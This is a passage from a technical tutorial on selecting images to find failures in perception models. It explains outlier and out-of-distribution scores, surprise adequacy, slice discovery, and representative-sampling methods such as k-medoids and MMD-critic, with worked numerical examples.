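# Selecting Outliers and Data Slices to Find Failures in Perception Models

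## Choosing which images to inspect

A perception model is a neural network that takes in sensor data, usually camera images, and outputs a description of what they show. An image classifier gives the whole image a single label. An object detector puts a label and a bounding box on each object. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, lane marking or vehicle. All of these models make mistakes, even on ordinary inputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) reports an accuracy of close to 91% for the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which means it mislabelled about one ordinary test image in eleven.

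Finding a model's mistakes requires comparing its outputs with the right answers (the labels), which come from people. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) explains that this stays expensive because if a program could supply the right answers automatically, nobody would need the neural network. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) estimated the cost of labelling road video in a project with Hyundai. Google Cloud then charged about 0.87 dollars for each segment of an image that one worker labelled. With five to ten segments per image and three workers labelling each segment for reliability, one second of video at 24 frames per second would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars. A camera running at that rate records about two million frames a day.

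A team with a large pool (the inputs, labelled or not, that it picks from) may have the money or patience to inspect only a few hundred images, so it must choose which ones.

### Embeddings, density and distribution

Most automatic methods start from an embedding, which is the list of numbers that one layer of a neural network, usually a late one, computes for an image. Papers on software testing call much the same thing an "activation trace". An embedding of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the feature space. Images that the network processes in similar ways are close together in this space.

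Training images are dense in some parts of the feature space and sparse in others. A density estimate approximates how dense they are at a given point. An outlier score is a single number for how unusual a new image is, based on either the estimated density around it or its distance from the training images.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data, as defined in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). Many papers treat "outlier" as a synonym, but an outlier is an input that lies far from the others, whichever distribution it came from. For example, a horse-drawn cart filmed by the same cameras on the same streets as the training set is in-distribution, no matter how isolated its embedding is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong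 Questions* (2025) uses the same distinction to criticize feature-based scores, which measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training inputs and so do not settle which distribution it came from.

New data can also differ from the training data in more than one way. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, $p(x)$, changes but the relation between image and label, $p(y|x)$, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. "Semantic shift" has several definitions, so a claim that a score detects it means little unless the reader knows which one is meant. Ferreira and colleagues reserve the term for familiar classes with an unfamiliar appearance, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when a pedestrian detector was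 trained on summer images. They use "novelty" for objects of no known class, such as a dog crossing the road when the model has no dog class. Dario and colleagues count new classes as semantic shift too. The 2025 paper on safety assurance uses the term for changes in the labels themselves.

Papers on finding failures commonly report precision, recall and AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged images that are positives, meaning images of the kind sought, and recall is the share of all positives that are flagged. When people inspect flagged images to find failures, precision is the fraction of those images that turn out to be failures. Both measures depend on the threshold for flagging an image. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is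 perfect. Because AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, it doesn't reflect how rare positives are, and a good AUROC can accompany low precision when failures are few. The definition of a positive also varies between papers. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection counts inputs from outside the training distribution, but Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that for safety one should count the model's wrong predictions instead.

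### What the inspection is for

A team looking for individual failures wants inputs on which the model's output is wrong by the task's own standard. That standard is clear for a classifier, but for a model that outputs a quantity, someone has to choose how much error to tolerate. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict a steering angle. They counted errors at eleven tolerances, from 0 to 25 degrees, and averaged the counts.

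A different team may want systematic errors. Here the unit is a slice, a subset of the data whose members share an attribute, and the error is systematic when the model does markedly worse on the slice than elsewhere. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), on medical images, writes the condition as

$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

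where $e$ is the error rate, $S_{y,\text{attr}}$ is the set of images of class $y$ that have the attribute (a particular acquisition view, for instance) and $S_{y,\neg\text{attr}}$ is the set of images of the same class that lack it. How much worse is "markedly"? *Domino* (2022), which introduced a well-known slice discovery method, leaves the margin as a number $\epsilon$ that depends on the application.

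A useful slice must have a high error rate, and its images must also fit one description that a person can understand, a property known as coherence. As Plumb, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), a random handful of misclassified images has a very high error rate but may have nothing else in common. In an example from *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), engineers who learn that a model is right on only 35% of images of tennis rackets without people know what to collect more of, but they learn very little from hearing that it is right on 30% of some particular set of 20 images.

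Or the team may only want the overall error rate. In the notation of *DeepSample* (2024), a pool of $N$ unlabelled images has a true failure proportion

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

with $z_i = 1$ where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. The task is to estimate $\theta$ from a labelled sample far smaller than $N$. Any single failure is of no special interest here; what counts is that the sample has failures in about the right proportion.

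Zhang and colleagues measured how much these aims conflict. They compared 15 selection methods on images, text and Android applications, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels. In the classification tasks, the method that found the most errors was a score that compares an input's distance from training examples of its predicted class with the gap between classes. It found an average of 105 errors with an average budget of 125 labels. But accuracy on the inputs it selected differed from accuracy on the whole test set by an average of 73 percentage points, compared with about 2 for random selection. The difference is large because a set chosen to contain many errors does not represent the rest of the data. The classifiers were small by current standards (the largest had about 2.4 million parameters) and many did not process images, so the direction of the result is more likely to hold for large vision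 models than the exact numbers are.

The same experiments show that finding more failures doesn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. On one small classifier of film reviews, selecting by the productive score found about 123 errors, and random selection found about 21. Zhang and colleagues then clustered the errors by similarity, treating each cluster as one underlying fault. The 123 errors fell into two clusters on average, and the 21 into four. Cluster counts depend on the clustering method, and selecting by the score did find more clusters than any competing method when averaged over all the classification tasks. Still, a long list of errors can repeat the same problem, which *DeepGD* (2023) tries to avoid by selecting inputs that differ from one another.

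Software-testing researchers usually also aim to select inputs for retraining. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, treats this as a separate task from estimating accuracy and from ranking error-revealing inputs first. The separation seems justified, because in Zhang and colleagues' classification tasks, retraining on the inputs chosen by the method that found the most errors lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 points.

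### Before deployment and at run time

All of this assumes a stored pool of images and people with time to inspect them. Before deployment, only the order of the images matters, because the team labels from the top of the list until the budget runs out. Afterwards, it can collect more data or change the model.

Run-time monitoring takes place while the model is in use. Dario and colleagues study it on an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway during landing. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub note in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) that no true labels are available at that point. A monitor can only trigger a reaction, such as a handover to a human operator or to a simpler and safer system. Because it must flag or pass each image as it arrives, engineers have to set a threshold in advance, and every false alarm interrupts a system that was working.

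The two settings often use the same scores. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) traced the history of one family of scores, which measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. Its inventors designed it to judge whether a test set is demanding enough, and researchers have since used it to choose inputs for testing and retraining and to detect OOD inputs. This overlap is why so much of the evidence about selecting images for inspection comes from papers about monitoring. That evidence is usable if one checks what the monitor had to detect. Guérin and colleagues call inputs on which the model fails, whatever their origin, "out-of-model-scope". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also aims to detect these inputs, and observes that even the training set, which is in-distribution by definition, often contains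 images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Outliers, representative samples and slices

An invented example makes the quantities concrete. A pool holds 10,000 road images, and the model fails on 500 of them. An outlier score flags 300 images, of which 120 are failures. (In a real project nobody would know the figure of 500 without labelling the whole pool.)

Selecting outliers, as the score in the example does, assumes that a model fails where its training data are thin. *MetaSel* (2025) justifies one such score by arguing that the less likely an input's activations are, given those of the training inputs, the less familiar the input is to the network and the greater the chance of a wrong prediction. *OoDAnalyzer* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of cats and dogs from the team's own work that had learned from only dark dogs and light cats and did badly on a test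 set with many white dogs and black cats. Gaps in the training data caused the errors, which puzzled the team for several weeks. But when an expert looked up the training images closest to one misclassified white dog, he found white cats. A score that measured only distance from the training set might well have missed this dog, because it was near plenty of training data, all of it of the wrong class.

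A representative sample is an input or set of inputs that stands for the bulk of a dataset. *Aries* (2022) states that accuracy on the selected set should be close to accuracy on the whole dataset. A team that samples at random doesn't need to assume anything about where failures lie. Other methods group the images into clusters and take a few from each, which assumes that the model succeeds or fails on images in the same cluster together. Either approach will mostly find common kinds of failure.

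Slice discovery methods are algorithms that propose high-error slices without being given the attributes that define them. They depend on failures forming groups, on the embedding placing each group in one region, and on a person being able to name what its images have in common. Developers do not have to list the attributes beforehand, which is useful because, as Plumb and colleagues observe, collecting the relevant metadata would require them to anticipate every relevant type of systematic error. However, these methods need labelled data, whereas a team can compute outlier scores or draw a random sample before labelling any images in the pool. *Domino*, for example, formally defines the problem with a trained classifier and a labelled dataset as inputs.

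The terms used in this last family can be confusing. Plumb and colleagues use "blindspot" for a systematic error of the model, and *ESCAPE* (2023) notes that "blind spots" and "unknown-unknowns" are both used for the same thing. (Chen and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" for OOD inputs that a model misclassifies with high confidence.) Below, we use "systematic errors" for the model and "blind spot" for a kind of failure that a selection method tends to miss. For example, the misclassified white dog is a failure of the classifier, and if an outlier score ranks it as ordinary, it is also in the score's blind spot.

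## How outlier scores are computed

Whether a score ranks that white dog as ordinary depends on how it turns an embedding into a number. Most feature-based scores follow the same procedure. An engineer runs the training images through the trained network, records one layer's activations as each image's embedding, and fits a description of where these embeddings lie. A program then embeds every image in the pool, scores each embedding against the description, and sorts the images by score. People inspect the sorted images from the top down.

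In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. It had 50,000 training images and produced 512 activations per image, a common scale in this research. Recording the activations for the whole training set takes one pass over the data and gives a table of about 26 million numbers, which can be reused for any number of new images. The activations came from the second-to-last layer, which *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) says is often used. The last layer turns these activations into one number per class, called a logit. Using a different layer or network can change the ranking.

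The formulas below all give higher scores to more unusual inputs. Some papers use the opposite sign, so ordinary inputs get the higher scores.

### Distance to class means

The crudest description of the training set is its mean, and the matching score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from it. This distance gives a difference of one unit the same weight in every activation, although some activations vary far more than others across the training images. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

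$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of the new image and $\mu$ is the mean of the training embeddings. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each activation varies and how strongly pairs of activations vary together.

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features, centred at zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Point A is at (20, 0) and point B is at (0, 5). Their Euclidean distances from the centre are 20 and 5, so A ranks first. When features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This gives 2 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks first. A is farther from the centre, but along a feature that varies much more. If the training embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 13.5% of them have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 2, and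 about 4 in a million have one of at least 5.

The matrix also accounts for correlation between features. If two features have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) have the same Euclidean distance from the centre. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.5 and 6.7, because the two features usually rise and fall together, and in the second point one is high while the other is low.

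A classifier's embeddings usually form one cloud per class, so a single mean describes them badly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured the distance to the nearest class instead:

$$M(z) = \min_c \, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Each class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, but all classes share one covariance matrix. This matrix is the average of the separate classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that it differs from the covariance of the whole dataset, which the gaps between class means would inflate. The classes share a matrix because each has too little data to estimate its own well. A covariance matrix for 512 activations has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.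 The drawback is that a class of very similar images and a class of very varied ones get the same spread, so the score will tend to overstate how unusual members of the varied class are.

Ranking images by $M$ also ranks them by how low their density is under the nearest class's Gaussian, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The constant is the same for every class when the classes share a covariance matrix.

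Lee and colleagues justify the assumption that embeddings are Gaussian with the softmax function, which a classifier uses to turn its logits into class probabilities. If every class had Gaussian embeddings with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities would have the softmax form, so the embeddings of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian. This inference is weak because other distributions lead to the same form. As support, they assigned test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the classifier, but this result mainly requires well-separated class means. Sun and colleagues tested the embeddings of each class for normality, and the test rejected it. With large samples, such a test can reject normality over slight departures, so the result alone doesn't show how much this affects the ranking.

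A result labelled "Mahalanobis" may involve more than this formula. Lee and colleagues also change each image slightly to lower its distance before scoring it, and they combine scores from several layers in a weighted sum, with weights from a small classifier trained on validation examples. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, the plain score detected 54.5% of a set of house-number photographs, and the score with both additions detected 96.4%. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, left the method out of their comparison because it needs OOD examples during development, although Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune it with training data only.

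Nitsch and colleagues' own method for classifying road users fits the Gaussians to the logits and measures the distance to the predicted class. It then converts the squared distance into a probability with the chi-square distribution, the same calculation that gave the percentages for A and B above. They also tried cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the logit vector and the class mean and ignores the spread of the class.

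### Distance to neighbours

A score can avoid any assumption about the shape of the clouds by measuring the distance to individual training images. In Sun and colleagues' method, the program divides every embedding by its length, computes the Euclidean distance from the new embedding $z$ to each training embedding, sorts the distances and returns the $k$-th smallest:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

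where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training embedding. With $k=1$, a single stray training image can make a new image next to it look ordinary. A larger $k$ requires a whole group of training images nearby. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10, and 200 for a similar dataset with 100 classes, after trying values from 1 to 5,000.

This distance also gives an estimate of density, with a larger distance meaning a lower density. A ball of radius $r_k$ around the new embedding contains $k$ of the $n$ training embeddings, so the density there is roughly $k/n$ divided by the volume of the ball.

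Using local distances corrects the ranking in the two-point example. If a thousand training points were drawn from that Gaussian, without any rescaling, the nearest one to A would typically be about a third of a unit away, and the nearest one to B about two and a half units away. B therefore ranks first, as it does under the Mahalanobis distance, even though these distances are Euclidean. The first ranking was wrong because it used distances from the centre.

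Some methods average the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours instead of using only the distance to the $k$-th. Tkachenko and Mueller do this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Embeddings or Predictions*, a blog post by the software company Cleanlab. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does the same for segmentation models, whose encoder produces a grid of embeddings for each image. The method scores every position in the grid against a library of embeddings from the training images, producing a map of unusual regions. To rank whole images, a team would still have to reduce each map to one number, such as its maximum.

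*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold for flagging an input from the reference data alone, so it needs no examples of unusual inputs. With 10,000 reference images and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the method computes each reference image's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, sorts these distances in ascending order, and uses the 9,500th as the threshold.

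Distances to neighbours have a weakness when some regions of the feature space are naturally sparser than others. Suppose the embeddings of one class lie about 1 unit apart and those of another about 10 units apart. A new image 6 units from the edge of the tight class seems more out of place than one that is 10 units from its neighbours in the loose class, but the neighbour distance ranks the second image first. The local outlier factor addresses this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. It first replaces each distance with a "reachability distance",

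$$\text{reach}_k(z, o) = \max\{\, r_k(o),\ \lVert z - o \rVert \,\}$$

where $o$ is a training embedding and $r_k(o)$ is the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The maximum keeps the density from exploding when $z$ almost coincides with $o$. The local density of $z$ is the inverse of the average reachability distance to its $k$ neighbours $N_k(z)$, and the factor is the ratio of their average density to its own:

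$$\ell_k(z) = \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(z)} \text{reach}_k(z,o) \right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}_k(z) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(z)} \frac{\ell_k(o)}{\ell_k(z)}$$

A value near 1 means that the input's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours. In the example, the image near the tight class would get a factor of roughly 6 and the image in the loose class a factor of roughly 1, which reverses their order.

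### Density estimates

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually Gaussian, on every training embedding and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new point:

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_H(z - z_i)$$

The kernel $K_H$ sets the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth $H$ sets its width. Training images close to $z$ contribute a lot and distant ones almost nothing, so the estimate can fit distributions of any shape. In practice, the bandwidth and the number of dimensions strongly affect the estimate. The outlier score is $-\log \hat f(z)$, which rises as the density falls.

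Another option is to train a second neural network, a generative model, to assign a density to any input. One type, the normalizing flow, learns an invertible function $g$ that maps the training data onto a standard Gaussian. The density of an input then follows from the change-of-variables rule:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right|$$

The first term is the density of the mapped point under the standard Gaussian $p_Z$, and the second corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. The score is $-\log p(x)$. In the two-feature example, the ideal flow divides the first coordinate by 10. It maps A to (2, 0) and B to (0, 5), which gives scores of about 6.1 and 16.6. A flow that could only shift, rotate and rescale space would rank points by their Mahalanobis distance, but a real flow can also bend space.

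The input $x$ may be the image itself or an embedding. Nitsch and colleagues note that flows take too much memory for large inputs, so earlier work applied them only to a short vector of activations inside a network. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research showing that densities from deep generative models, such as flows, are unreliable for detecting OOD inputs.

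### Surprise adequacy

Software testing researchers arrived at much the same quantities under different names. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) defined two measures of how surprising an input is, given the activation traces (embeddings) of the training set.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) is the negative logarithm of a kernel density estimate:

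$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(\alpha(x))$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the activation trace of $x$ in one chosen layer. To limit the cost, Kim and colleagues drop neurons whose activations barely vary across the training set. For classifiers they estimate a separate density for each class, from the training inputs that the model assigns to that class, and look up the new input under its own predicted class. Their reasoning is that an image may be an odd example of a cat even if it is not odd compared with the training set as a whole.

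Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances. The program finds the training trace $\alpha(x_a)$ nearest to the new input among those with the same predicted class. From there, it finds the nearest trace $\alpha(x_b)$ with any other predicted class. Then

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}$$

Two inputs can both be 3 units from their nearest trace of the same class but have different DSA scores. If the nearest trace of another class is 6 units from that same-class trace, DSA is 0.5; if it is 2 units away, DSA is 1.5. The same deviation gives a higher score where the classes are closer together, since it could take the input across a class boundary. Zhang and colleagues found the most errors with this kind of score.

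DSA would probably give the misclassified white dog a low score. The numerator is small because the dog is close to white cats, which belong to the predicted class, and the denominator is probably large because those cats are far from the dark training dogs.

DSA applies only to classifiers, while LSA also works for regression networks. A network that predicts a steering angle has no class boundaries, and Kim and colleagues warn that an input may be far from its nearest training trace and still lie in a crowded part of the space. Weiss and colleagues also object that DSA depends on single training points, so an input that happens to be close to a noisy training example looks unsurprising.

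Kim and colleagues originally used surprise scores to judge a whole test set. They divided the range of surprise, up to a limit, into equal intervals and measured the share of intervals that contained at least one input from the set. They wanted inputs that were "sufficiently but not overtly surprising", because an extremely surprising input may have nothing to do with the task. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign is of little use for testing an animal classifier. A team that inspects only the most surprising inputs loses the limit's protection against such irrelevant ones.

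### Scores from the model's output alone

A different family of scores ignores the training set at inspection time and uses only what the model outputs for the new image. A classifier with $C$ classes turns its logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The oldest commonly used score is one minus the largest softmax probability, $1 - \max_i p_i$. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the largest probability to detect wrong predictions and, as a separate task, OOD inputs. The paper also warns that this probability, taken by itself, is a misleading measure of confidence.

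Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed the Gini score for ordering test inputs:

$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i^2$$

$\xi$ is the chance that two class labels would differ if they were drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. In a three-class example from Feng and colleagues, the output (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64 and goes to the front of the queue, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) scores 0.34 and goes to the back.

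These scores often rank outputs the same way, but not always. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) tie under the maximum probability. The Gini score ranks the second higher (0.625 against 0.5) because its probability is more spread out. A third score, one minus the gap between the two largest probabilities, ranks the first higher. With only two classes, all three scores give the same ranking, because each depends only on the larger probability and falls as it rises.

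Softmax has a property that limits all three. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores cannot register the overall level of the logits. The energy score keeps that information:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, is usually 1. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give identical probabilities, but the second set has an energy 5 units higher and so is scored as more unusual. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The maximum probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

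Classifier training alone does not force energy to track the density of the inputs, although Liu and colleagues argue that the two are aligned because training lowers energy on the training data. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit for an image changes its energy by that amount without changing the loss. Energy may still track density in a particular network, but this has to be tested.

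Feature-based scores measure distance or density, while probability scores measure how evenly the model splits its prediction between the classes it knows. An ordinary image of something halfway between two classes can therefore have a high probability score and a low feature-based one. The reverse also happens. Nitsch and colleagues describe a classifier for pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists that may label a deer as a car with high confidence, because softmax must divide all the probability among those four classes.

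The probability scores also work only for classifiers. For networks that output a quantity, *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* describes Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times on the same image, switches off a random selection of neurons each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as the score.

### What the scores cost

In the table, $n$ is the number of training images, $m$ is the number of activations per image, and $C$ is the number of classes. Every row except the last lists the computation needed in addition to running the network once to get the embedding.

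| Score | Kept after fitting | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | $C$ means and one $m \times m$ matrix | $C$ distances, whatever the size of $n$ |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | $n$ embeddings | up to $n$ distances |
| Local outlier factor | $n$ embeddings and their local densities | up to $n$ distances, then $k$ comparisons |
| Kernel density, LSA | $n$ embeddings | $n$ bump heights, fewer with one density per class |
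| DSA | $n$ embeddings and predicted classes | two searches among the embeddings |
| Generative model | a second trained network | one pass through it |
| Maximum probability, Gini, energy | nothing | a sum or maximum over $C$ outputs |

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, timed several of these scores on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Ordering a test set took about 1 second with the Gini score or the maximum probability and 60 seconds with a Mahalanobis score fitted separately to each class. LSA with one density per class took 152 seconds, and DSA took 1,060. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* had described LSA as requiring more computation than DSA. Which of the two is slower probably depends on the implementation, since Weiss and Tonella's LSA compares an input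 only with training images of its predicted class and can use only the neurons that vary most.

Memory and numerical stability can be harder constraints than time. Weiss and Tonella calculate that DSA on 1,600 activations, with eight threads each handling 32 images at once, could need more than 98 gigabytes of memory at its peak. Kernel density estimates on many activations can crash because the program cannot represent the covariance matrix precisely enough. Weiss and Tonella mostly prevented these crashes by adding a small number to the matrix's diagonal. The Mahalanobis distance requires inverting the covariance matrix, which Sun and colleagues point out can also be unstable.

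Most of the slow scores can be computed faster. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search finds nearest neighbours within milliseconds, even among billions of images. For surprise adequacy, Weiss and colleagues propose keeping only a sample of the training set. Using a tenth of the images would take about a tenth of the time. They suggest three ways to draw the sample for DSA: at random, by taking the least surprising training images first to leave out noise, or by dropping images nearly identical to one already kept. Only the random sample suits LSA, because dropping near-duplicates would lower the density where the training data are densest.

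These differences seldom matter when choosing a score for inspection before deployment. Feng and colleagues call the time needed to run a network negligible next to the cost of labelling, and even the 18 minutes that DSA took on MNIST are short compared with the days people would need to label the images. But the differences can rule out a method on a vehicle with limited hardware, which must score every frame as it arrives.

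## Choosing representative images, and what they can establish

People who work down a list sorted by outlier score see the strangest images first and may never reach an ordinary one. Researchers use "representative" for both typical images and random samples. A program can pick out typical images to show what most of the pool looks like, but a team can't use them to estimate how often the model fails. That estimate requires images drawn at random with known probabilities. A random sample can still summarize the pool poorly, because it may contain many near-duplicates and nothing from the smaller groups.

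### Prototypes and criticisms

A long-established way to summarize a pool is k-medoids. It looks for a set $S$ of a fixed number of images that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \in S} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, so that each image in the pool adds its distance to the nearest chosen one. A program typically starts from some initial set and keeps swapping chosen images for others as long as the total falls. The result consists of real images that a person can look at, which an average of embeddings would not.

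A toy example shows how this method differs from the alternatives. In a pool of 100 images, 90 are nearly alike, 9 form a small group, and one resembles nothing else. Their embeddings lie on a line, with the large group at 0, the small group at 10 and the lone image at 50. K-medoids minimizes the total distance from each image to its nearest selected image. If it selects two images, it takes one from each group, because leaving out the small group would add 90 to the total (nine images at a distance of 10), while leaving out the lone image adds only 40. If it selects three, it also takes the lone image.

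Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples alone rarely convey a complicated dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, first picks typical images, called prototypes, and then "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly. It measures how well a set of prototypes matches the pool by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

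$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(z_i,z_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(z_i,z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(z_i,z_j)$$

The kernel $k$ measures the similarity between two embeddings. It is usually Gaussian, so it equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is the same for every choice of prototypes. The second lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes are close to many images, and the third raises it when they are close to one another. The program adds one prototype at a time, choosing the image that lowers the discrepancy most.

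In the toy pool, suppose the kernel is about 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The squared discrepancy is then the sum of the squared differences between each group's share of the pool and its share of the prototypes. If all the prototypes come from the large group, it is $0.10^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.018$. If one of two prototypes came from the small group, it would be 0.33, because a group with 9% of the images would have half the prototypes. MMD-critic first chooses from the small group at its sixth prototype, and it chooses dozens more before it includes the lone image. Because it reproduces the proportions of the pool, it leaves out small groups when there are few prototypes. *UniPROT*, a recent method that matches prototypes to the data with optimal transport, gives every prototype the same weight and reports better representation of minority classes in imbalanced benchmarks.

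Choosing prototypes one at a time may not give the best set, but it achieves at least about 63% of the best possible score if adding a prototype never lowers the score and helps less as the set grows. Jitkrittum's journal-club slides (2017) list conditions that ensure this, including that the similarity between any two different images in a pool of $n$ be below about $1/n^3$. For 10,000 images, that is one part in a trillion. At that level, the kernel gives different images almost no similarity, so any choice of prototypes scores about the same. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The procedure may therefore still work well with a useful kernel, but this has to be tested experimentally.

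To find criticisms, the program computes the witness function, which compares how densely the pool and the prototypes fill the space around a point:

$$f(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(z,z_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} k(z,z_j)$$

The witness function $f$ is positive where the prototypes leave out something common and negative where there are too many prototypes. Criticisms are the images with the largest absolute values of $f$. After five prototypes from the toy pool, $f$ is −0.10 in the large group, 0.09 in the small one and 0.01 at the lone image. An outlier score would rank the lone image first, but the witness function ranks it last because one image in a hundred makes little difference to how well the prototypes match the pool.

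In practice, criticisms do include outliers, possibly because of a second term in the objective. MMD-critic adds the log determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix, which rewards variety. If an image has a similarity of 0.8 to a criticism already chosen, adding it lowers this term by about 1.0, far more than any witness value in the toy pool can offset. Adding an isolated image doesn't lower the term. Jitkrittum asks in the last slides what would happen without it.

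Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tried the method on photographs of dogs, using embeddings of 2,048 numbers from a classifier. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes, which the paper calls unusual but potentially frequent. In a pilot study described in the paper and shown in Jitkrittum's slides, four men assigned new photographs to one of six similar groups of animals. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of random images and 56% with all the images. Adding criticisms to the prototypes slowed them down from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes per question. With four participants and standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points, the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance. The task also tested how well people understood the groups, not whether they could find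 a model's mistakes.

### Covering the space

Greedy k-centre selection tries to minimize the largest of the distances that k-medoids adds up, so that no image in the pool is far from a chosen one. It starts with any image and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. The largest remaining distance is never more than twice the best achievable. To see why, suppose that after $m$ choices the farthest image is at distance $r$ from its nearest chosen image. Together with the chosen images, it makes $m+1$ images that are all at least $r$ apart. For any other set of $m$ centres, two of these images must share a nearest centre, and that centre must be at least $r/2$ from one of them.

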